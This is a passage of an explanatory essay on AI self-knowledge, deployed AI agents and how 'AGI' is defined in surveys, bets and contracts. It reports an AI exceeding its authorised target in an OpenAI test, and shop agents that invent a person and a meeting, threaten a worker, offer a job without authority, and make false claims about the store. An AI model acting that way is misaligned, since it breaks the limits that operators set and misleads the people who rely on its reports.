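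Later experiments partly reproduced this result but made it less impressive. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two very large open models. At the best settings, Qwen3 reported an injection in 54% of its usable answers, but it named the right concept in at most 14%. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". At one promising setting, injections also led it to say in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald still think it was detecting something.

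Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that models were detecting injections specifically. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Two models that had passed the original test often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. Even when the models could name the prompt as the cause, they couldn't distinguish it from an injection. A third model, Qwen2.5, almost never reported an injection, so it did not show the original effect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced detection in another Qwen model, but leaves open whether that model could pass the stricter test.

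Models that detect injected thoughts may be reacting to any disturbance, without telling one kind from another. Even perfect detection would fall far short of knowing a goal, because an injected thought about bread isn't something the model is trying to achieve.

### Stated preferences and actual choices

Another way to look for errors is to compare what models say they value with what they choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and then to choose what to do in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models had to pick one of two values every time, Llama 3.1 405B's stated ranking had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the ranking its choices implied.

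The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the first part, because the rankings then reflected only its firmer preferences. But when models could also give these answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to zero or below for many of them, since they often declined to choose. The form of the questions can therefore create a gap between what a model says it prefers and what it chooses. A model that nearly always answers "depends" may not have a fixed ranking that it could misreport.

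Even if a model ranks outcomes consistently, the ranking may not be a goal. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, gave seven models pairs of outcomes to choose between, such as saving the lives of people from different countries. The choices were so consistent that a ranking based on some of them correctly predicted 94% of the others. The researchers then asked the models for essays, translations and other texts, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition.

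Judges who didn't know about the promises compared texts written for an outcome the model liked with texts written for one it disliked. They preferred the first kind 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have written better texts, because those written after an instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. So the models had stable preferences between outcomes but didn't work harder for the ones they preferred. A conscientious human translator might likewise do equally good work whichever charity a client supports.

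*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers with their moves in the last round of several games, when they had no later rounds to plan for. Predictions based on the answers were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with.

### Keeping to an authorised target

People often set limits when they assign a goal, so a system can also depart from the goal by exceeding those limits. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a test of whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

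This is good evidence that Astra keeps to such limits much better, at least in the conditions OpenAI tested, but it doesn't show that Astra never exceeds them. A model that exceeded them in 3% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 attempts without doing so.

The test measures behaviour, not self-knowledge, since a model that oversteps may know that it is doing so. But the change in behaviour between Sol and Astra is large enough that the same self-description couldn't be right for both. A model that relied on a general picture of AI assistants would describe itself in much the same way whichever of the two it was. Researchers could check whether the models do this by asking each one in advance how often it would overstep.

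### How well people know their own aims

People make similar mistakes, so perfect self-knowledge would be an unfair standard for machines. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than about 26% counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Some explained their choice by pointing to features that only the wrong face had. Psychologists call this failure to notice the swap *choice blindness*.

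Lindsey ran a comparable test on Claude Opus 4.1 by inserting the word "bread" where it didn't belong in the model's side of a conversation. When asked about the word, the model said it was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intended. A stray word is easier to spot than a swap between two similar strangers, which can make the model look better than the volunteers. People would also be much less likely to overlook a swap if they cared more about the choice.

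People also misjudge how they will feel, and they often choose their goals based on these predictions. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after their tenure decision. On a seven-point scale, they predicted about 5.9 if they got tenure and 3.4 if they didn't. Among academics who had been through the decision in the previous five years, those who got tenure reported about 5.2 and those who didn't reported about 4.7. The predicted gap was nearly five times as large as the reported one, though the predictions and reports came from different people.

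People show much the same flattering bias that Blandfort and Pawar found in models. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, asked students whether they would buy a flower at an upcoming charity event. 83% said they would, but the students expected only 56% of their peers to buy one. 43% actually did. Like the models, the students predicted others' behavior more accurately than their own.

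People still seem to be at least as good as models at reporting how they weigh the features of a choice. Plunkett and colleagues cite a best human correlation of about 0.80, compared with 0.75 for their best model after training in this kind of reporting, although other studies of people have found much less accurate reports. The comparison is rough because the people had no such training and the two groups took different tests.

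People can also learn about themselves by remembering what they have done, while a model usually starts each conversation without that record. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own past results, the correlation between the models' predictions and their behaviour rose from 0.04 to 0.19. But a separate model given the same results predicted their behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.28.

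## What deployed agents have done

Most tests of AI systems end within hours, and the testers decide beforehand what counts as success. Since 2025 several companies have instead left AI agents in charge of real projects for days or months, often with real money to spend. The longest-running of these projects began with a fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

### Anthropic's office shop

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the shop as a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It chose the stock, set prices, searched the web, kept notes and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and, without telling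 Claudius, acted as the wholesaler.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused requests for harmful goods, but it lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. The six cans cost $15 online, but Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

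One employee questioned the 25% staff discount because 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but resumed offering them within days. Gemma 2 had the same weakness in the button game, where it worked out the right choice and then chose a different one.

### The shopkeeper that took itself for a person

On 31 March 2025 Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that she did not exist, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

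Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes described a meeting at which security staff told it that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was human. The meeting never happened, but Claudius gave employees this explanation and then went back to normal.

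Claudius had a false belief about itself, and therefore about what it could do. This wasn't simple ignorance, since a model that can explain how language models work presumably knows that they have no bodies. Its goal wasn't clearly wrong either, since it was still trying to get goods to customers. The meeting it invented resembles the explanations people gave for choosing a photograph they had rejected. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode, and parts of the set-up had misled Claudius about its situation. A single episode in one run of an old model doesn't show how common such confusion is.

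### Better tools and an AI boss

The shop did much better later in 2025, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report. Claudius was upgraded to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and could see what it had paid for each item. It also had customer records, a proper web browser and a way to collect payment before ordering. It still had to ask a human before buying anything. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

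One of the most useful changes was a rule that Claudius must research prices and delivery times before quoting them. This raised prices and lengthened waits, but the quotes became realistic. As with the buttons, the model could do the work and mainly needed a routine that required it.

Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. This agent, which Anthropic named Seymour Cash, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. On some nights, the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours.

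Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful caused many of these problems. If so, Claudius may have been bad at its assigned goal of making a profit, or fairly good at a different goal, keeping customers happy. The refunds fit the second explanation, because the agents found other ways to be generous once discounts became harder to give. But an agent pursuing profit might have done the same if it judged each sad story separately, without adding up the cost.

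The agents also remained easy to fool. They were about to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions for January when an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. Claudius offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire. When Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the system in their newsroom, the reporters talked it into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5, *Il Sole 24 Ore* reports.

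### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs nevertheless concluded that vending machines had become "too easy" for the best models, in a launch post quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. In 2026 Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop, Andon Market, and handed it to an agent called Luna. SFist (2026) reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had to turn a profit while spending less than $100,000. But the launch post described the AI as free to do whatever it wanted with the space, and the founders didn't expect to make much money, so it wasn't entirely clear how much profit mattered.

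Luna had a company credit card and internet access. It chose the stock, dealt with suppliers and advertised jobs. Blooloop's *Andon Market* describes it interviewing applicants by phone. Luna told Sherwood News that it needed approval from people at Andon Labs for large purchases and for changes to policy or opening hours. The shop's blog post *On Running a Real Business*, written in Luna's voice, claims that the agent made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. Felix, a clerk, told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store" with an AI that has a checklist.

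Shortly after the store opened in April, Luna predicted a profit within three months. The founders told KTVU that this was unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*), and the store did not make a profit in that time. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a September report by the news site SFGate that the original $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 and that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives a loss of $62,000 in four months and mentions that rent was overdue and that Luna approved leave without proper thought.

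These figures may measure different things. A shop's cash falls by less than its losses if it hasn't paid its rent, and by more if it has bought stock it hasn't sold. Only the shop's accounts could show what each figure measures, but Luna was far from making a profit on either one.

Some of Luna's mistakes were typical of a beginner. It forgot to schedule staff for opening day, and Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices* reports that it bought too many toilet seat covers and put nothing in the windows. More strangely, it repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) adds that Luna made false claims about the store and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan by mistake.

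In August Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The decision seems reasonable, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written. According to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), humans reviewed the dismissal and carried it out. The staff were otherwise fairly happy. Felix called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off, which may be the same habit that Huxiu criticised.

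Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which opened in mid-April, has similar problems under Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that the café took in more than $5,700 in its first few weeks but had less than $5,000 of its budget left. By November it was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and the AI often cost as much to run as the café earned (Tuutti, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, 2026).

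### Ten thousand agents and one equation

While Luna was losing money, other agents found a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward. It had heard rumours that someone had solved two of them. The agents ran on an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that a fluid's flow always stays smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI's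 staff took this as a sign that the agents could solve Navier–Stokes too. They moved agents over from the other prize problems, showed them the new solution and passed the most useful ideas from group to group.

The successful group of about 10,000 agents finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens of text on this problem. Willison calculates that OpenAI's total of 300 billion tokens, which includes the other problems, would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. The internal model's cost may differ, but OpenAI's executives also spoke of "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*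 (2026).

People contributed more than one might expect from the number of agents. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the general approach. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of adopting a method that he and Levent Alpöge were already using, though OpenAI denies having seen their work. OpenAI's staff also chose the problem, divided up the agents and decided when to change direction. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. So although the agents did the mathematics, people did much of the managing that Luna had to do for itself.

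### Research that Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is much less certain than a checked proof, but rating errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large increase.

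Claude can lead a quarter of the work without making the whole much faster. If the 26% would have taken 26% of the researchers' time, and Claude now does it instantly while everything else goes at its old speed, the whole takes 74% as long and is 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The actual speedup could be higher, because Claude also speeds up the work that people lead. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast.

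An earlier experiment tested Claude's judgement about what to do next in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude scored 64% in April 2026, up from 51% the previous November. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* explains that the sessions stopped just before a researcher took a wrong turn. Even a much weaker judge could often choose better than the researchers at those points, so the score doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. The rise is still good evidence that Claude improved. Anthropic also said that Claude had not yet shown the taste to choose which problems matter most.

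### Why the proof succeeded and the shop did not

The projects differed in almost every condition that might affect an agent's success:

| | Goal | Feedback | Checking the result | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop | Profit, but with colleagues as customers | Sales and complaints over days | Easy to see a loss, hard to find its cause | Many tried to get free goods |
| San Francisco shop | Profit, or whatever the agent wanted | Few customers | The same | Staff, suppliers and shoppers |
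| Navier–Stokes | Prove or disprove an exact statement | Agents could test ideas by running code | A computer checked every step | Staff who wanted it to succeed |
| Claude-led research | Depends on the project | Quick for some experiments, slow for others | Often measurable, but not always | Colleagues who wanted it to succeed |

Slow feedback makes a business hard to improve. *Week 2* (Tally, 2026) is an AI agent's public log of its attempt to earn $10,000 online in 60 days. The agent completed all 52 of its scheduled work sessions in the first two weeks and earned nothing. Its new product page had 19 views. If 2% of viewers buy a good product, it still has a 68% chance of no sales after 19 views (0.98¹⁹), so the agent could hardly tell a good product from a bad one.

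Agents can also fail far more often at mathematics than at running a shop and still succeed. An approach that works once in a thousand attempts will almost certainly work at least once in 10,000 independent attempts, and a computer can pick out a success. OpenAI's agents shared ideas, so their attempts weren't independent, but they too could discard thousands of failures and lose only computing time. Luna had only one shop and one bank balance, so it couldn't discard its failures. Customers also have a reason to talk a shop's agent into discounts, but nobody gains by talking an agent out of a correct step in a proof.

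These differences seem important, but they may not explain the whole contrast, because the models and budgets differed too. OpenAI's internal model was far more advanced than Sonnet 4.6, and at public prices its Navier–Stokes work would have cost 65 times Luna's budget. Comparing the same model on both kinds of work gives better evidence. Astra solved nearly all the hardest FrontierMath problems, yet Epoch would not have accepted its office work without revision. This suggests the conditions matter even when the model stays the same.

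### Comparing Luna with a human shopkeeper

None of these businesses had a control group. Between the two phases of Project Vend, Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions, and its employees grew tired of pestering Claudius for discounts. Any of these changes could have raised profits. Nobody gave a person the same $100,000, lease and products to compare the results with Luna's.

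People also choose which cases to report. An agent's claim to own a blazer makes a better story than a routine reorder of crisps, so press reports probably exaggerate how often agents fail in strange ways. Successes are selected too. The newsletter Latent.Space describes how Astra built about a dozen software tools for its writers in roughly a month, and says it covered Astra because OpenAI offered the most generous trial. OpenAI tried several famous problems and announced the ones it solved. We can't work out a success rate from cases selected this way, but the selection doesn't weaken the Navier–Stokes result, because other failed attempts don't affect whether a proof is correct.

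The cases also go out of date quickly. Claudius went from regular losses to mostly profitable weeks within a year, so its first month is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Luna's results are more recent, but it launched with Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind Claude Fable 5.2. A newer model might run the shop profitably, or make different mistakes.

Human shopkeepers fail too. *Thinking About Opening a Coffee Shop?* (Smith, 2026) explains that even popular cafés close, often because of costs that first-time owners didn't budget for. But the usual statistics on business closures don't give a comparable failure rate, because Andon Market stayed open only as long as Andon Labs was willing to fund it as an experiment, while an owner losing her savings as quickly might have closed it. The right comparison would be the share of new owners with similar funds and premises who were still losing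 money after five months.

Without that figure, Luna's losses are weaker evidence of a gap between AI and people than its individual mistakes. Many new owners lose money and buy stock nobody wants, but very few would keep asking a clerk to pick up the same electrical cover, as Luna did.

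## Surveys, forecasts and contracts that rely on the term

People who write surveys, bets and contracts have to define "human-level" as a specific condition, even though researchers haven't agreed on how to compare an AI system with a person. A small change in the condition's wording can move the expected date of reaching it by decades.

### Every task or every occupation

The clearest example is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. They asked 1,714 of them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and 774 when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether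 or not employers adopted it.

To get a single date, Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' probabilities and found the year when the average reached 50%. The journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also gives the dates from earlier surveys:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

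The two dates should nearly agree, because an occupation consists of tasks. A machine that could do everything a nurse does, including deciding what to do next, could do a nurse's job. Once machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates are so far apart. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about a surgeon may have made full automation seem further away. Some respondents may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations. Only 15% of the researchers invited took part. This low response rate could bias both dates, but it can't easily explain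 the gap between them, because the survey assigned questions at random.

Even when the question was the same, respondents gave different dates depending on the form of answer requested. Respondents asked for the year when the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50% put it 17 years away. Those asked for the chance within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years, gave answers that put the 50% point 34 years away.

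Katja Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon". The 2023 forecasts already look dated. Respondents thought it would be 27 years before AI had a 50% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Within three years, OpenAI's agents had produced a computer-checked proof on one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, though one early result doesn't refute a 50% forecast. A computer can check a proof, but it will be much harder to tell when machines can do "every task", because nobody has a list of those tasks.

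### Asking when experts will agree

Other surveys have asked about AGI by name. In an early 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. This answer doesn't imply a date, because a respondent could still expect a new method to produce AGI by 2030.

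A forecaster can predict what experts will say about AI systems instead of judging the systems directly. In 2023 the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked experts whether there would be a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had arrived, and the 231 who answered split almost evenly.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute combined this approach with a detailed definition. It asked its panel for the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI existed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

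- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The definition compares AI with how well people worked in 2025, so the standard won't rise if people become more productive by using AI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI had arrived and, if it did, expected agreement in 2050. The survey ended almost four months before Astra's release, so it can't show whether the panel now thinks AGI has arrived.

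The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so it is not the year when experts think AGI becomes more likely than not. Someone who held exactly the median views would give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Their overall probability would be 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065, so it would reach 50% in about 2057.

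A footnote in the same article instead describes AGI as a system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". A system that beat 95% of professionals at everything, but never the best one, would meet only the main definition, while a system that beat the best people at nearly all work but failed at a single occupation would meet only the footnote's. Two panelists with the same expectations about technology could therefore give different dates if they remembered different versions.

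A forecaster's date for human-level AI is also a poor guide to how well they understand current progress. Epoch AI compared forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups predicted AI's progress in 2025 about equally well, so that year's results did little to settle which group was right about the longer term.

The economist Basil Halperin prefers to look at real interest rates (rates after inflation), a sign that doesn't depend on a definition of AGI. He told Roytburg that if investors expected AI to speed up economic growth, real rates should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Growth of 10% a year would mean real rates of around 10%. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on AI, but they are still far below that level, and Astra's release added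 little. Investors may be wrong, but they are forecasting an effect that people care about.

### The Marcus and Brundage test

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made a bet about AGI on 30 December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those stakes, Brundage would need to be at least 91% confident of winning to expect to come out ahead ($20,000/$22,000). Both agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

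They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Of the ten that remain, they expect ordinary adults to manage four, while two require an expert and four test the limits of the most proficient people:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
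| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Someone who could do all six tasks in the first two rows would still need two from the last row. Hardly any individual could pass, so passing is much harder than matching a well-educated adult. When Halperin said in September 2026 that AI had "absolutely" not reached AGI by this standard, he was not saying that it had failed to match most people.

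A change to the wording of the mathematics task could affect the outcome of the bet. The original task was to convert "arbitrary" published proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that rely almost entirely on results already in computer-readable libraries, and required success on 20 out of 20 papers. A system that could convert only this kind of proof would fail the original task but pass the new one. If it had also done seven other tasks, the change would decide the bet.

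Astra's formal version of the Navier–Stokes proof suggests that AI can now do this task for at least some proofs. The discovery itself is harder to judge. Marcus and Brundage require "little or no human involvement" and suggest a limit of about $1 million in computing per task. But OpenAI's staff directed the agents, and the agents' work would have cost several times that limit at public prices. A panel of judges with broad discretion will have to settle such cases. The list makes AGI easier to check, but the judges must still decide what counts as "Oscar-caliber".

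### The clause in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft once made far more valuable rights depend on AGI. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). Their 2019 contract became public in 2026 through Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), so it could in principle end a major investor's commercial rights by declaring that it had.

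Willison cites a report that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit for its earliest investors. Profit is easier to check than intelligence, but it also depends on the number of customers and the competition. A company might earn $100 billion from a mediocre chatbot with a billion subscribers, while a system that matched people at every task might earn much less if rivals sold equally good ones cheaply.

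In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even if AGI came sooner. But its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue would still end once the panel verified AGI. Its access to confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

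The panel reduced the conflict of interest, but OpenAI could still gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one. *Pathways to AGI* warns that a threshold like this may reward delay and shifting definitions even when the technology stays the same.

The companies changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies. So when Brockman welcomed the AGI era that September, his statement had no known effect on the deal. Under the October terms, a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have gone to the panel, whose approval would have ended the revenue share.

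OpenAI said the new terms gave both companies greater predictability. OpenAI also gained the right to sell all its products through Microsoft's rivals, so the companies may have had other reasons to renegotiate. The change doesn't prove that AGI could never work as a trigger. But the companies had tried defining AGI by work and by profit, then turned to expert judgement, before choosing calendar dates and a cap on payments.

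Other investors may still use the term. The Reuters article *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) cites a report that $35 billion of Amazon's planned investment would depend on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone or pursuing a stock market listing. As GeekWire points out, the public filing conceals the milestone, so nobody outside the deal can confirm that it refers to AGI.

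### Specific thresholds or a single word

A date works well for ending payments, but a government preparing for dangerous AI needs a condition about the technology. Participants in a January 2026 panel organised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) argued that definitions based on benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to look for systems that could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods, or influence military outcomes.

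A system could do any of these while remaining worse than people at something else. A system that can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs a power grid is dangerous even if it can't follow the plot of a film. Waiting for human-level AI could therefore mean acting too late. The term could also lead people to expect too much, because one more researcher of ordinary ability would hardly speed up science. Thousands of fast, cheap copies might, so the threshold should take speed and cost into account as well as skill.

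Specific thresholds also let forecasters find out sooner when they are wrong. In the spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. The experts could see within weeks that progress was faster than they had expected, whereas they had no comparable way to check their forecast of AGI in 2050.

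*Pathways to AGI* describes a threshold for economic effects proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer hires it after seeing its work, without knowing it is an AI. Mann would call AI "transformative" once it passed the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

Someone still has to choose the numbers for these thresholds. For example, people could reasonably disagree about whether Claude's estimated 26% of Anthropic's research and development counts as "much" of it. A list of thresholds may also leave out a danger nobody foresaw, which a broader term would cover.

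A single term is also easier to use in public. Most voters and legislators won't follow a dozen technical thresholds, but they can quickly grasp the idea of a machine that can do whatever people can do, and they can start preparing for it without agreeing on exactly when it arrives. Even the Federation of American Scientists' panel discussed AGI timelines, and several participants saw shortening expert forecasts as a reason to plan early.

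The same simplicity makes the term useful in marketing. The Chinese commentator 吴 (2026) observes in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that "the AGI era" condenses a long list of test results and qualifications into one phrase, which presents a product launch as a historic event. Altman himself had called AGI an extremely vague term shortly before Astra's release.

Even if the word is useful in public debate, laws and contracts don't have to use it. A minister can tell voters that the country must prepare for AGI, then propose a law that requires companies to notify the government when AI leads half of their research. The law would have to specify how to measure that share and who checks the figure, but officials could enforce it without deciding whether any system was AGI.
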